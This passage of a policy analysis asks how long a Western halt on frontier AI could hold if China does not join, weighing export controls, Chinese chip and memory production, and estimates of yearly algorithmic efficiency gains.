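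Switching to chips outside American jurisdiction would help China less. The foreign direct product rule covers the advanced AI chips that TSMC makes, wherever they end up. A foreign data center could install Huawei chips instead, but Garcia Herrero puts two leading Chinese chips 55 to 75 percent below an H100 in performance. Chinese chips are also scarce, and sending them abroad would leave fewer for data centers in China.

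### Whether the rule is on firm legal ground

Before the rule appeared, Stanciuc reported doubts that BIS could regulate cloud computing, because Congress had designed the agency's powers for physical goods. The House had passed a bill to grant the authority explicitly, but the Senate had not. BIS has a better legal argument for a license requirement on chips and their use than it would have had for regulating the cloud service directly. An operator could still argue that renting chips to a new tenant does not count as transferring them.

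BIS issued the rule without first inviting public comment, citing its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centers. In its press release, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

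The rule also makes claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal, which Morrison Foerster considers "contestable". Lawmakers may settle some of the doubts. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported in November that they were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defense bill.

### Rented chips during a halt

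Chips rented outside China are the easiest part of China's compute to take away. An operator can lock out a tenant within minutes, whereas the United States cannot recall a chip from China. Friendly governments could also inspect the data centers or seize the equipment.

If the United States and its partners cut off China's access to every rented chip on the first day of a halt, China would lose 23 percent of its compute, by the Institute for Progress estimate, and need about 30 percent longer to do the same work. The effect could be larger, because some of the rented chips are newer and better connected than those at home. But China would keep any weights it had downloaded before the cutoff and its domestic chips, which can already complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a single site.

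Cutting off rentals long before a halt also has a drawback. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training back to China and use foreign data centers mainly to run finished models. Losing the option to rent also makes smuggled chips more valuable, at a time when some operators in Southeast Asia are looking for buyers for their chips. If those chips reach China, the United States will no longer be able to cut off access to them.

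## Chips made in China

Smuggled and rented chips come from American designers and allied factories, so governments outside China can at least try to cut them off. China's own factories would keep adding to its compute even if enforcement were perfect. Over a halt of five or ten years, their output could matter more than all the chips China has now. The slowest step in production, which in 2026 is memory, limits how quickly that output grows.

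### From wafers to finished chips

A foundry prints circuits on round silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. An AI chip contains one or more processor dies in a package with memory. The number of chips a country can finish in a year is roughly:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ processor dies per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work. Memory sets a cap on the result, because a processor without it is useless.

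SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from September 2025, conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expects Huawei's AI chips to need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of that size.

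SMIC does not publish its yields. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of small phone dies work, and the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of very large dies working. At that density, about 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies would work, and Huawei would get about 5.9 million chips a year from 20,000 wafers a month. The Tom's Hardware article *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports a yield of only 20 percent for Cambricon, a Chinese company that competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Even at Cambricon's yield, Huawei would get 3.4 million chips a year.

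But Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 is only 1.5 million chips, because Huawei cannot get enough memory for more.

### The memory shortage

HBM is hard to make because each stack contains eight or more memory dies, and one bad layer or connection can spoil the whole stack. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the turn of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's output for the year depends on four supplies of memory:

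| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

More than 40 percent of this compute depends on foreign memory. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities, but this memory delivers data less than half as fast as the 950DT's. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads a user's whole request at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. Training also processes many words at once, so a determined developer could probably train on these chips, though less efficiently.

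Only 120,000 H100-equivalents use Chinese HBM, and even that figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. In early December, Huawei presented a future chip, the Ascend 960DT, to prospective customers and asked them to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei's researchers are due to describe a custom HBM design in February 2027, with a connection twice as wide as the newest standard's, but a conference paper does not show that a factory can make the part cheaply or in large numbers.

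The shortage should ease if CXMT expands as planned. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis projections in which CXMT devotes 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 65 to 75 percent of the resulting HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller company. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

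Smuggled memory could add to this. Epoch AI calculates that ten times Huawei's domestic memory supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion, and dismisses smuggling on that scale as implausible. A single training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs far less memory. Finishing it in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, or about 57,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes of HBM each. At Epoch AI's price of $15 a gigabyte, and with a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, the memory for the Ascends would cost about $100 million, or 4% of the value of the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme.

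### Processor dies from TSMC

Much of the computing power Huawei has sold as Chinese came from chips with foreign parts. Researchers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules prohibited TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, so Huawei ordered them through a front company. Epoch AI identifies the company as Sophgo and estimates that it bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers in 2024.

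AI Frontiers puts the number of dies at more than 2 million. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire) says nearly 3 million were made in 2023 and 2024, and suggests that TSMC may have made most or all of the processors in Huawei's 910B and 910C chips.

Epoch AI's production figures are consistent with this. Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. The 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two, so these chips contain about 1.5 million dies. The 430,000 910Cs expected in 2026 need another 860,000. If packaging ruins one chip in five, Huawei would need about 3 million dies in all, which is almost exactly McGuire's figure. Huawei could therefore have built all of these chips without SMIC, although SMIC may still have made some of the dies.

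The data center at Horinger probably depends on the same supply, because nearly all of its chips are 910Cs. It shows that China can assemble a large cluster from Chinese-branded chips, but not that Chinese factories could have made those chips.

### Printing fine patterns without EUV

SMIC has to make its processors with DUV machines. The best of these use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, against 13.5 for EUV, and focus it through a film of water, a method called immersion. In one exposure, such a machine can print lines about 80 nanometers apart. To put them 40 nanometers apart, the foundry prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Finer patterns need three or four exposures. SMIC used this method, called multipatterning, to make "7-nanometer" chips in 2022, which CSIS describes as well beyond what experts had thought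 possible. (These names are now labels for generations of chips and don't measure any part of them.)

Repeated exposure lowers output because a layer that needs four exposures occupies a machine for about four times as long. It also lowers yield, because the foundry has to align each exposure with the previous one to within a few nanometers, and every additional round of printing and etching can introduce defects. If 30 additional steps each ruined 1 percent of the dies, the foundry would lose about a quarter of them.

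SMIC also takes longer than TSMC to make chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for a similar process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC's engineers therefore wait much longer to find out whether a change has improved the yield.

Multipatterning can continue to improve, but each improvement costs more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent, and TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's for the rest of the decade.

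### China's own EUV machine

An EUV machine built in China would remove most of these difficulties. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype that worked much like ASML's machines, which create the light by firing lasers at droplets of tin. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 5-nanometer chips with it by 2026 and to reach volume production by 2027. CSIS also described a more experimental method that would get the light from a beam of electrons.

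Epoch AI expects China to produce usable advanced lithography machines only after 2030. Huawei's public plans fit that forecast better than the earlier target. Huawei plans to use DUV processes for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, and would be unlikely to do so for its flagship chip if it expected to have EUV machines in volume by 2027.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to make up for its lack of EUV by stacking circuits. Its LogicFolding technique bonds one layer of processor circuits on top of another, so two layers of older transistors fit in the area of one. Huawei is starting with phone chips and expects to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031, it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process, which TSMC plans to introduce in 2029.

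Stacking works best with small, cool dies, and AI processors are large and hot. In an Epoch AI example where 70 percent of phone dies work, half of the two-layer stacks of those dies would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks of the largest AI dies would, even before counting bonding failures. But American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi of the Netherlands, a leading supplier, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. The United States could still restrict these tools before Huawei needs them in large numbers.

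### How the chips compare

The table lists peak speed in petaflops (10<sup>15</sup> operations a second) for calculations on 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for inference. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory.

| Chip | Release | Peak 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
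| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | About 8 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 35 | 22 |

Nvidia's lead is smaller on the 8-bit numbers more common in training, but the 950DT is still only half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The 950 also has a lower peak speed than the older 910C. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful chips in quantity, while Epoch AI points out that Huawei chose smaller dies, probably to get more working ones from each wafer. Both explanations can be true, since Huawei would have had less need for smaller dies if SMIC's yields were good.

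Huawei does better on memory and price. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two have equal memory bandwidth per dollar. That makes Ascend chips more competitive for running models than for training them. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* also reports real competition in inference hardware but not in training. Huawei is far behind in energy efficiency, as Horinger's power needs show. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its previous generation.

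Software may be the largest obstacle to training. The developers who push Nvidia's chips hardest have spent years correcting its CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is harder to use. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, though its specifications suggest 76 percent. CANN should improve as more Chinese developers use it, and Huawei designed the 950 to work more like an Nvidia chip, which makes it easier to program.

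Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, any two of which can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's new SuperPoD links 8,192, although distant chips share slower connections. On paper, one SuperPoD of Ascend 950s has the computing power of about 4,100 H100s, so seven SuperPoDs could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days if they reached 40 percent of peak speed. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how often chips have to wait for data from distant ones.

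### Falling share, rising output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against Nvidia's 23 million. The Chinese total would be about 1.1 million, based on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. American supply is larger than Nvidia's figure because Google also designs chips. Epoch AI counted 2 million H100-equivalents of these shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

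Other Chinese designers are growing quickly from a low base. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, Cambricon planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from an expected 142,000 in 2025. Cambricon needs the same scarce HBM as Huawei, so some of its growth may reduce the number of chips Huawei can make.

McGuire made the strongest case that the controls are working. In December 2025 he calculated that Huawei's output would drop relative to Nvidia's, from 5 percent in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, even under "very aggressive assumptions" about Huawei's production. He assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

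This is good evidence of a growing lead, but not of a ceiling on Chinese production. By Epoch AI's ratings for each chip, Huawei's annual output would more than triple, from about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 2 million in 2027, even as its share fell by more than half.

McGuire's upper scenario for 2025 has also held up better than the official figure. The US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000, the same number as in McGuire's scenario. The gap may be mostly a matter of definition, because many of those chips contained foreign dies and memory. But a government that relied on a ceiling would need to know about chips with foreign parts too.

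### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that will make it independent, because Chinese companies have less reason to spend money on worse Chinese chips if they can buy good American ones. This concern has influenced policy. McGuire writes that the Trump administration approved sales of the H200 partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor.

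China's chip industry has expanded under the controls. Huawei has a long-term plan to remove American components from its supply chain, including chip design software. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that Huawei launched a toolmaking company, SiCarrier, and that Huawei's factories could match or exceed SMIC's capacity. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon were set to expand their share of the Chinese market as Beijing pressed for self-reliance. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

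Market share is weak evidence of growing output, though. Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share in China had "dropped to zero", and Chinese companies would have gained most of the market after that even if they had made no additional chips. It is also unclear how much of the investment the controls caused, because China was already subsidizing its chip industry heavily in the 2010s, before the United States restricted AI chips.

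Controls on chips and controls on tools have different effects. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei already cannot meet demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted this in September, even as it moved the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters. More customers cannot increase production while memory is short, although their revenue helps pay for new factories and they find faults in CANN. A ban on tools limits production directly. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received its first EUV machine in 2019, it would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. On that account, the controls have greatly reduced China's output so far, even if they also increased its determination.

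The two views differ mainly on what happens next, and 2027 should be a good test because it is the first year in which Huawei will have neither its stockpile of foreign HBM nor many TSMC dies. If Huawei's output falls that year, or grows only as fast as smuggling does, foreign parts explain most of its earlier growth. If output grows with Chinese memory, and teardowns of the 950 find Chinese dies, Huawei's dependence on foreign parts is ending.

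A new SMIC production line that uses Chinese lithography machines would be stronger evidence of independence, because a foundry that can grow only with imported machines still depends on foreign suppliers. It would also be stronger evidence if a leading Chinese developer trained its best model on Ascend chips when it could have used Nvidia's, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

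### Machines, spare parts and the MATCH Act

China already has many deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which past controls on new sales do not affect. A lithography machine depends on its manufacturer much more than an AI chip does, because it needs replacement parts, adjustments and specialist engineers to keep printing accurately. The Dutch government could reduce what existing Chinese factories produce by stopping ASML from supplying these, which no control on chips can do.

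The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would try to use this dependence. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would ban ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* reports that the bill targets immersion DUV machines, including support for those already delivered, and gives allies 150 days to match its rules. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). In December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until the following year. China therefore has time to buy more machines and parts before any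 ban takes effect.

Even a strict servicing ban would do little to limit the supply of processor dies. At a yield of 35 percent, the Ascend 950s that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 need about 44,000 wafers, or 6 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity. The processor dies for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP need about 2,300 wafers, or little more than one day of that capacity. If the ban halved SMIC's output, China could still prioritize AI chips and make phone chips with the remaining capacity.

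The bill could do more to limit memory production, because CXMT has much further to expand and memory makers also need DUV machines. AI Frontiers notes that CXMT has faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC, and that the rules in 2025 still let foreign suppliers ship some tools and materials to the factories that serve Huawei. Controls on memory factories are probably the most useful ones still available for limiting how many AI chips China can finish, but they become less effective with each machine CXMT receives before the rules tighten.

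### Keeping foreign foundries closed

The TSMC dies show that China can also get around the limits of its own factories by ordering from factories elsewhere. If packaging ruined one chip in five, 3 million dies would provide about 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 31 simultaneous runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The processor wafers reportedly cost about as much as three weeks' worth of servers in the Supermicro case, although Huawei also needed memory.

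The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging companies new procedures for checking such orders. Under the rule, a foundry has to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data center chip unless there is evidence that it isn't. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

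- the designer is on an approved or authorized list and attests that the chip falls below the performance limit;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and verifies the number of transistors;
- an approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

The second and third of these allowed an unlisted designer to place an order as long as someone trustworthy checked the finished chip. The November 2026 rule narrows them. According to Morrison Foerster, which routes an unlisted designer can use now depends on where it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. This addresses the weakness that Huawei exploited, because a front company now has to hide its owner as well as its chip's purpose.

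The foundry rules should be easier to enforce than those on finished chips. Very few foundries outside China can make such processors in quantity, and an order for millions of large dies is hard to disguise from the engineers who make them. But TSMC did not catch one such order until 2024, and the rules do not affect anything SMIC makes.

### When Chinese output alone could be enough

Epoch AI's production figures imply dates by which China could complete particular training runs with its own chips, though Epoch AI does not forecast those dates itself. The table counts only Ascends with Chinese HBM, starting in 2026. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and 1 million in 2028, and assumes steady growth in between.

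After 2028, output stays at 1 million a year in the slow case and rises to 12 million in 2030 in the fast case. The 12 million figure is the low end of a rough estimate that Epoch AI based on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. The last column assumes that Ascends run at only 20 percent of their peak speed during training.

| Training run completed in 100 days | Enough chips at 40% of peak speed | Enough chips at 20% of peak speed |
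|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Late 2026 | Late 2026 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, fast case | 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, slow case | Mid-2030 | 2033 |

These dates assume that China puts every chip into clusters that work well together, and building and connecting those clusters would add months. The dates also leave out the slower-memory 950PR, chips from other Chinese designers, smuggled HBM, and the 2 million H100-equivalents China already has, all of which would make them earlier. McGuire's aggressive scenario, which does not limit Huawei to Chinese memory, would provide enough chips for 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027.

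Chinese HBM is the most uncertain part of the forecast. If Downing is right that no Chinese company is producing it in volume yet, and the expansion starts a year late, most of these dates would be about a year later. The date for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be late 2027.

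## Getting the same capability from less computing power

The computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls every year, because developers find better training methods and prepare better data. The dates by which Chinese factories could supply a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> or 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP are based on the assumption that such a model will always need a run of that size. How long a ceiling could last depends on the speed of this algorithmic progress, and estimates of that speed differ by more than a factor of ten.

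### How researchers measure it

If a developer trains several models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, capability rises with compute along a curve. A better method shifts the curve, so a smaller run reaches the same capability. If a given capability took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with last year's methods and takes 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with this year's, the yearly efficiency factor is 4.

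Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate this factor from existing models. The simpler one is to find the models that reached a given capability level with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. Few models qualify at any one capability level, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models gives an annual improvement by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million.

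The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods.

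The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation used one recipe throughout. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which lets ln *F* fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, with no loss of capability. The compute required therefore falls each year by a factor of *e*<sup>1.77</sup>, or about 6.

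The result depends heavily on *k*. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

### From threefold to sixtyfold

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, which covered only pretraining. The high one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by a colleague of Barnett's. It fits trend lines to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and estimates a factor of 16 to 60. Commenters discussed whether inefficient models such as Grok had inflated the result by making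 later models look better. At capability levels without those models, the factors were still 16 to 26.

Other estimates of the efficiency gain are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 or 4 times a year, including a guess by Amodei, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

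Part of the disagreement is about what the factor should measure. Distilling a strong model takes far less compute than reaching its capability for the first time. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities using 3 percent of its training compute. Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing models.

If a halt began before anyone had built a dangerous model, China would have none to imitate, and the rate of 60 would be far too high. The rate of 6 from Ho and colleagues is a better guide because they excluded distilled models. But an American company might already have built a dangerous model without releasing it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, the newest of them far more capable than the company's best public one. If a model like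 that proved dangerous and China could gain access to it, the faster rates would apply.

### Why the price of AI is a different measure

Some people also cite a figure of 13 times a year, but that is how fast the cost of running AI has fallen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. In the full analysis, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that costs have fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter since 2023, which compounds to about 13-fold a year.

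Running costs can fall while training compute rises. A developer may train a small model for much longer than usual, or distill it from a large one, so that it is cheap to run. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices without making training more efficient. The 13-fold fall therefore affects how widely people can use a finished model, but it is weak evidence of how many chips China needs to train one.

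Even as a measure of price, 13 may be too high for the market as a whole. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on benchmarks, so they may be just as sensitive to the choice of tests.

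### How long a ceiling could last

Let *R* be the danger threshold divided by the largest training run that China can carry out when the halt begins. If *R* is 1 or less, there is no ceiling. Otherwise, better methods divide the threshold by *a* every year, and new chips multiply China's largest run by *h*. The gap shrinks by a factor of *a* × *h* a year, so it closes after *t* years, when (*a* × *h*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

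*t* = ln *R* ÷ (ln *a* + ln *h*)

The table shows the number of years until China reaches the threshold.

| Yearly efficiency factor (*a*) | *R* = 10, no growth in chips | *R* = 10, chips double yearly | *R* = 100, no growth in chips | *R* = 100, chips double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

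For a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, *R* is already below 1, because Horinger alone can complete such a run in 36 days. For a threshold of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, *R* is about 36 if China uses only Horinger for 100 days, and about 6 if it pools a quarter of its chips. If efficiency improves threefold each year, China would cross that threshold without new chips in 3.3 years using Horinger alone, or 1.6 years using the pool.

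A ceiling that lasts ten years needs *a* × *h* to stay below 1.26 if *R* is 10, or below 1.58 if *R* is 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, so a country that spent a constant sum on chips each year, and replaced its old ones, could pass 1.26 through better hardware alone, without improving its methods. Export controls deny China some of that improvement, though its own chip output is growing. A ceiling could also last ten years if the starting gap were large enough, but at a threefold improvement a year *R* would have to be about 59,000, which means a danger threshold of roughly 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP against the pooled chips.

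The formula keeps *a* and *h* constant, but they would change during a halt. If the factor stayed at 3 for a decade, a run that takes 29,000 H100s today would fit on half of one. Nobody has good grounds for extrapolating that far. The case for a lasting ceiling therefore depends on progress in China slowing sharply once the West had stopped.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

One reason to expect a slowdown is that some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

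Epoch AI describes experiments that may explain much of this progress. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Extrapolating to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. On this account, developers achieved a large part of the measured progress by making their runs bigger, and needed few new ideas. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A country with a fixed stock of chips could not continue that growth, so it would miss the efficiency gains that come with it.

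The experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. And Chinese developers can already train at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, where methods that need large scale should work well.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the correction is probably small, because AI companies compare their methods every few months and runs don't grow much in between. In an invented example, a company's new model uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> with the previous year's methods, a gain of 3.3 times. If the company had kept the run at the previous year's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the gain would have been only 2.5 times. With *R* = 100 and no new chips, using 2.5 instead of 3.3 in the formula extends the ceiling from 3.8 years to 5.

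Progress also looks substantial in experiments where scale plays little part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them, using at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. This estimate is among the lowest available, and it leaves out post-training and whatever companies keep secret. Even at this rate, a ceiling would last 3.6 years if *R* is 10, or 7.3 years if *R* is 100.

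A large share of these gains comes from work on data, which is harder to control than chips. A government can count chips, but a team that filters text or writes practice problems for a model needs few of them and is hard to tell apart from any other software team.

### Research in China after the West has stopped

Finding better methods takes compute, because most ideas fail and researchers have to run experiments to learn which. Tadepalli concludes that this is a reason for rules that limit the compute companies use for research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model of the whole industry in which slower growth in compute reduces capabilities through both smaller training runs and slower discovery of new methods. If that is right, *a* and *h* are not independent, and keeping chips out of China lowers both.

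In the formula that Tadepalli uses, cutting compute to a tenth slows progress to about 35 percent of its normal speed if the number of researchers stays the same. An efficiency gain of 6 times a year then becomes 1.9 times, and a gain of 3 times becomes 1.5 times. A ceiling with *R* = 100 lasts about 7 years at the 1.9 rate and nearly 12 at the 1.5 rate.

This is the most favorable realistic calculation for a halt without China. It assumes that the threshold is a hundred times China's largest run, that normal progress is near the bottom of the estimates, and that China can't add any chips or learn anything from abroad. A tenth of the compute may also be too low a figure for a national project. American companies hide their methods from each other and probably repeat many of the same experiments, which a single pooled project could avoid.

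A Western halt would slow China further if it also stopped Western research and publication. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold development back for more than a few months. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could track them and interview them regularly about their work. Without China's consent, however, inspectors could interview only researchers in the West.

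It is unclear how much Chinese labs depend on what Western researchers publish. The leading American companies already keep their best methods secret. When METR reported on Anthropic's research, the company removed details that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has become the world leader in the number of AI publications. A halt would cut off new Western papers, open software and models to learn from, which should slow Chinese progress noticeably. But China would still have a very large research community and everything published before the halt. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

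### AI systems that do research

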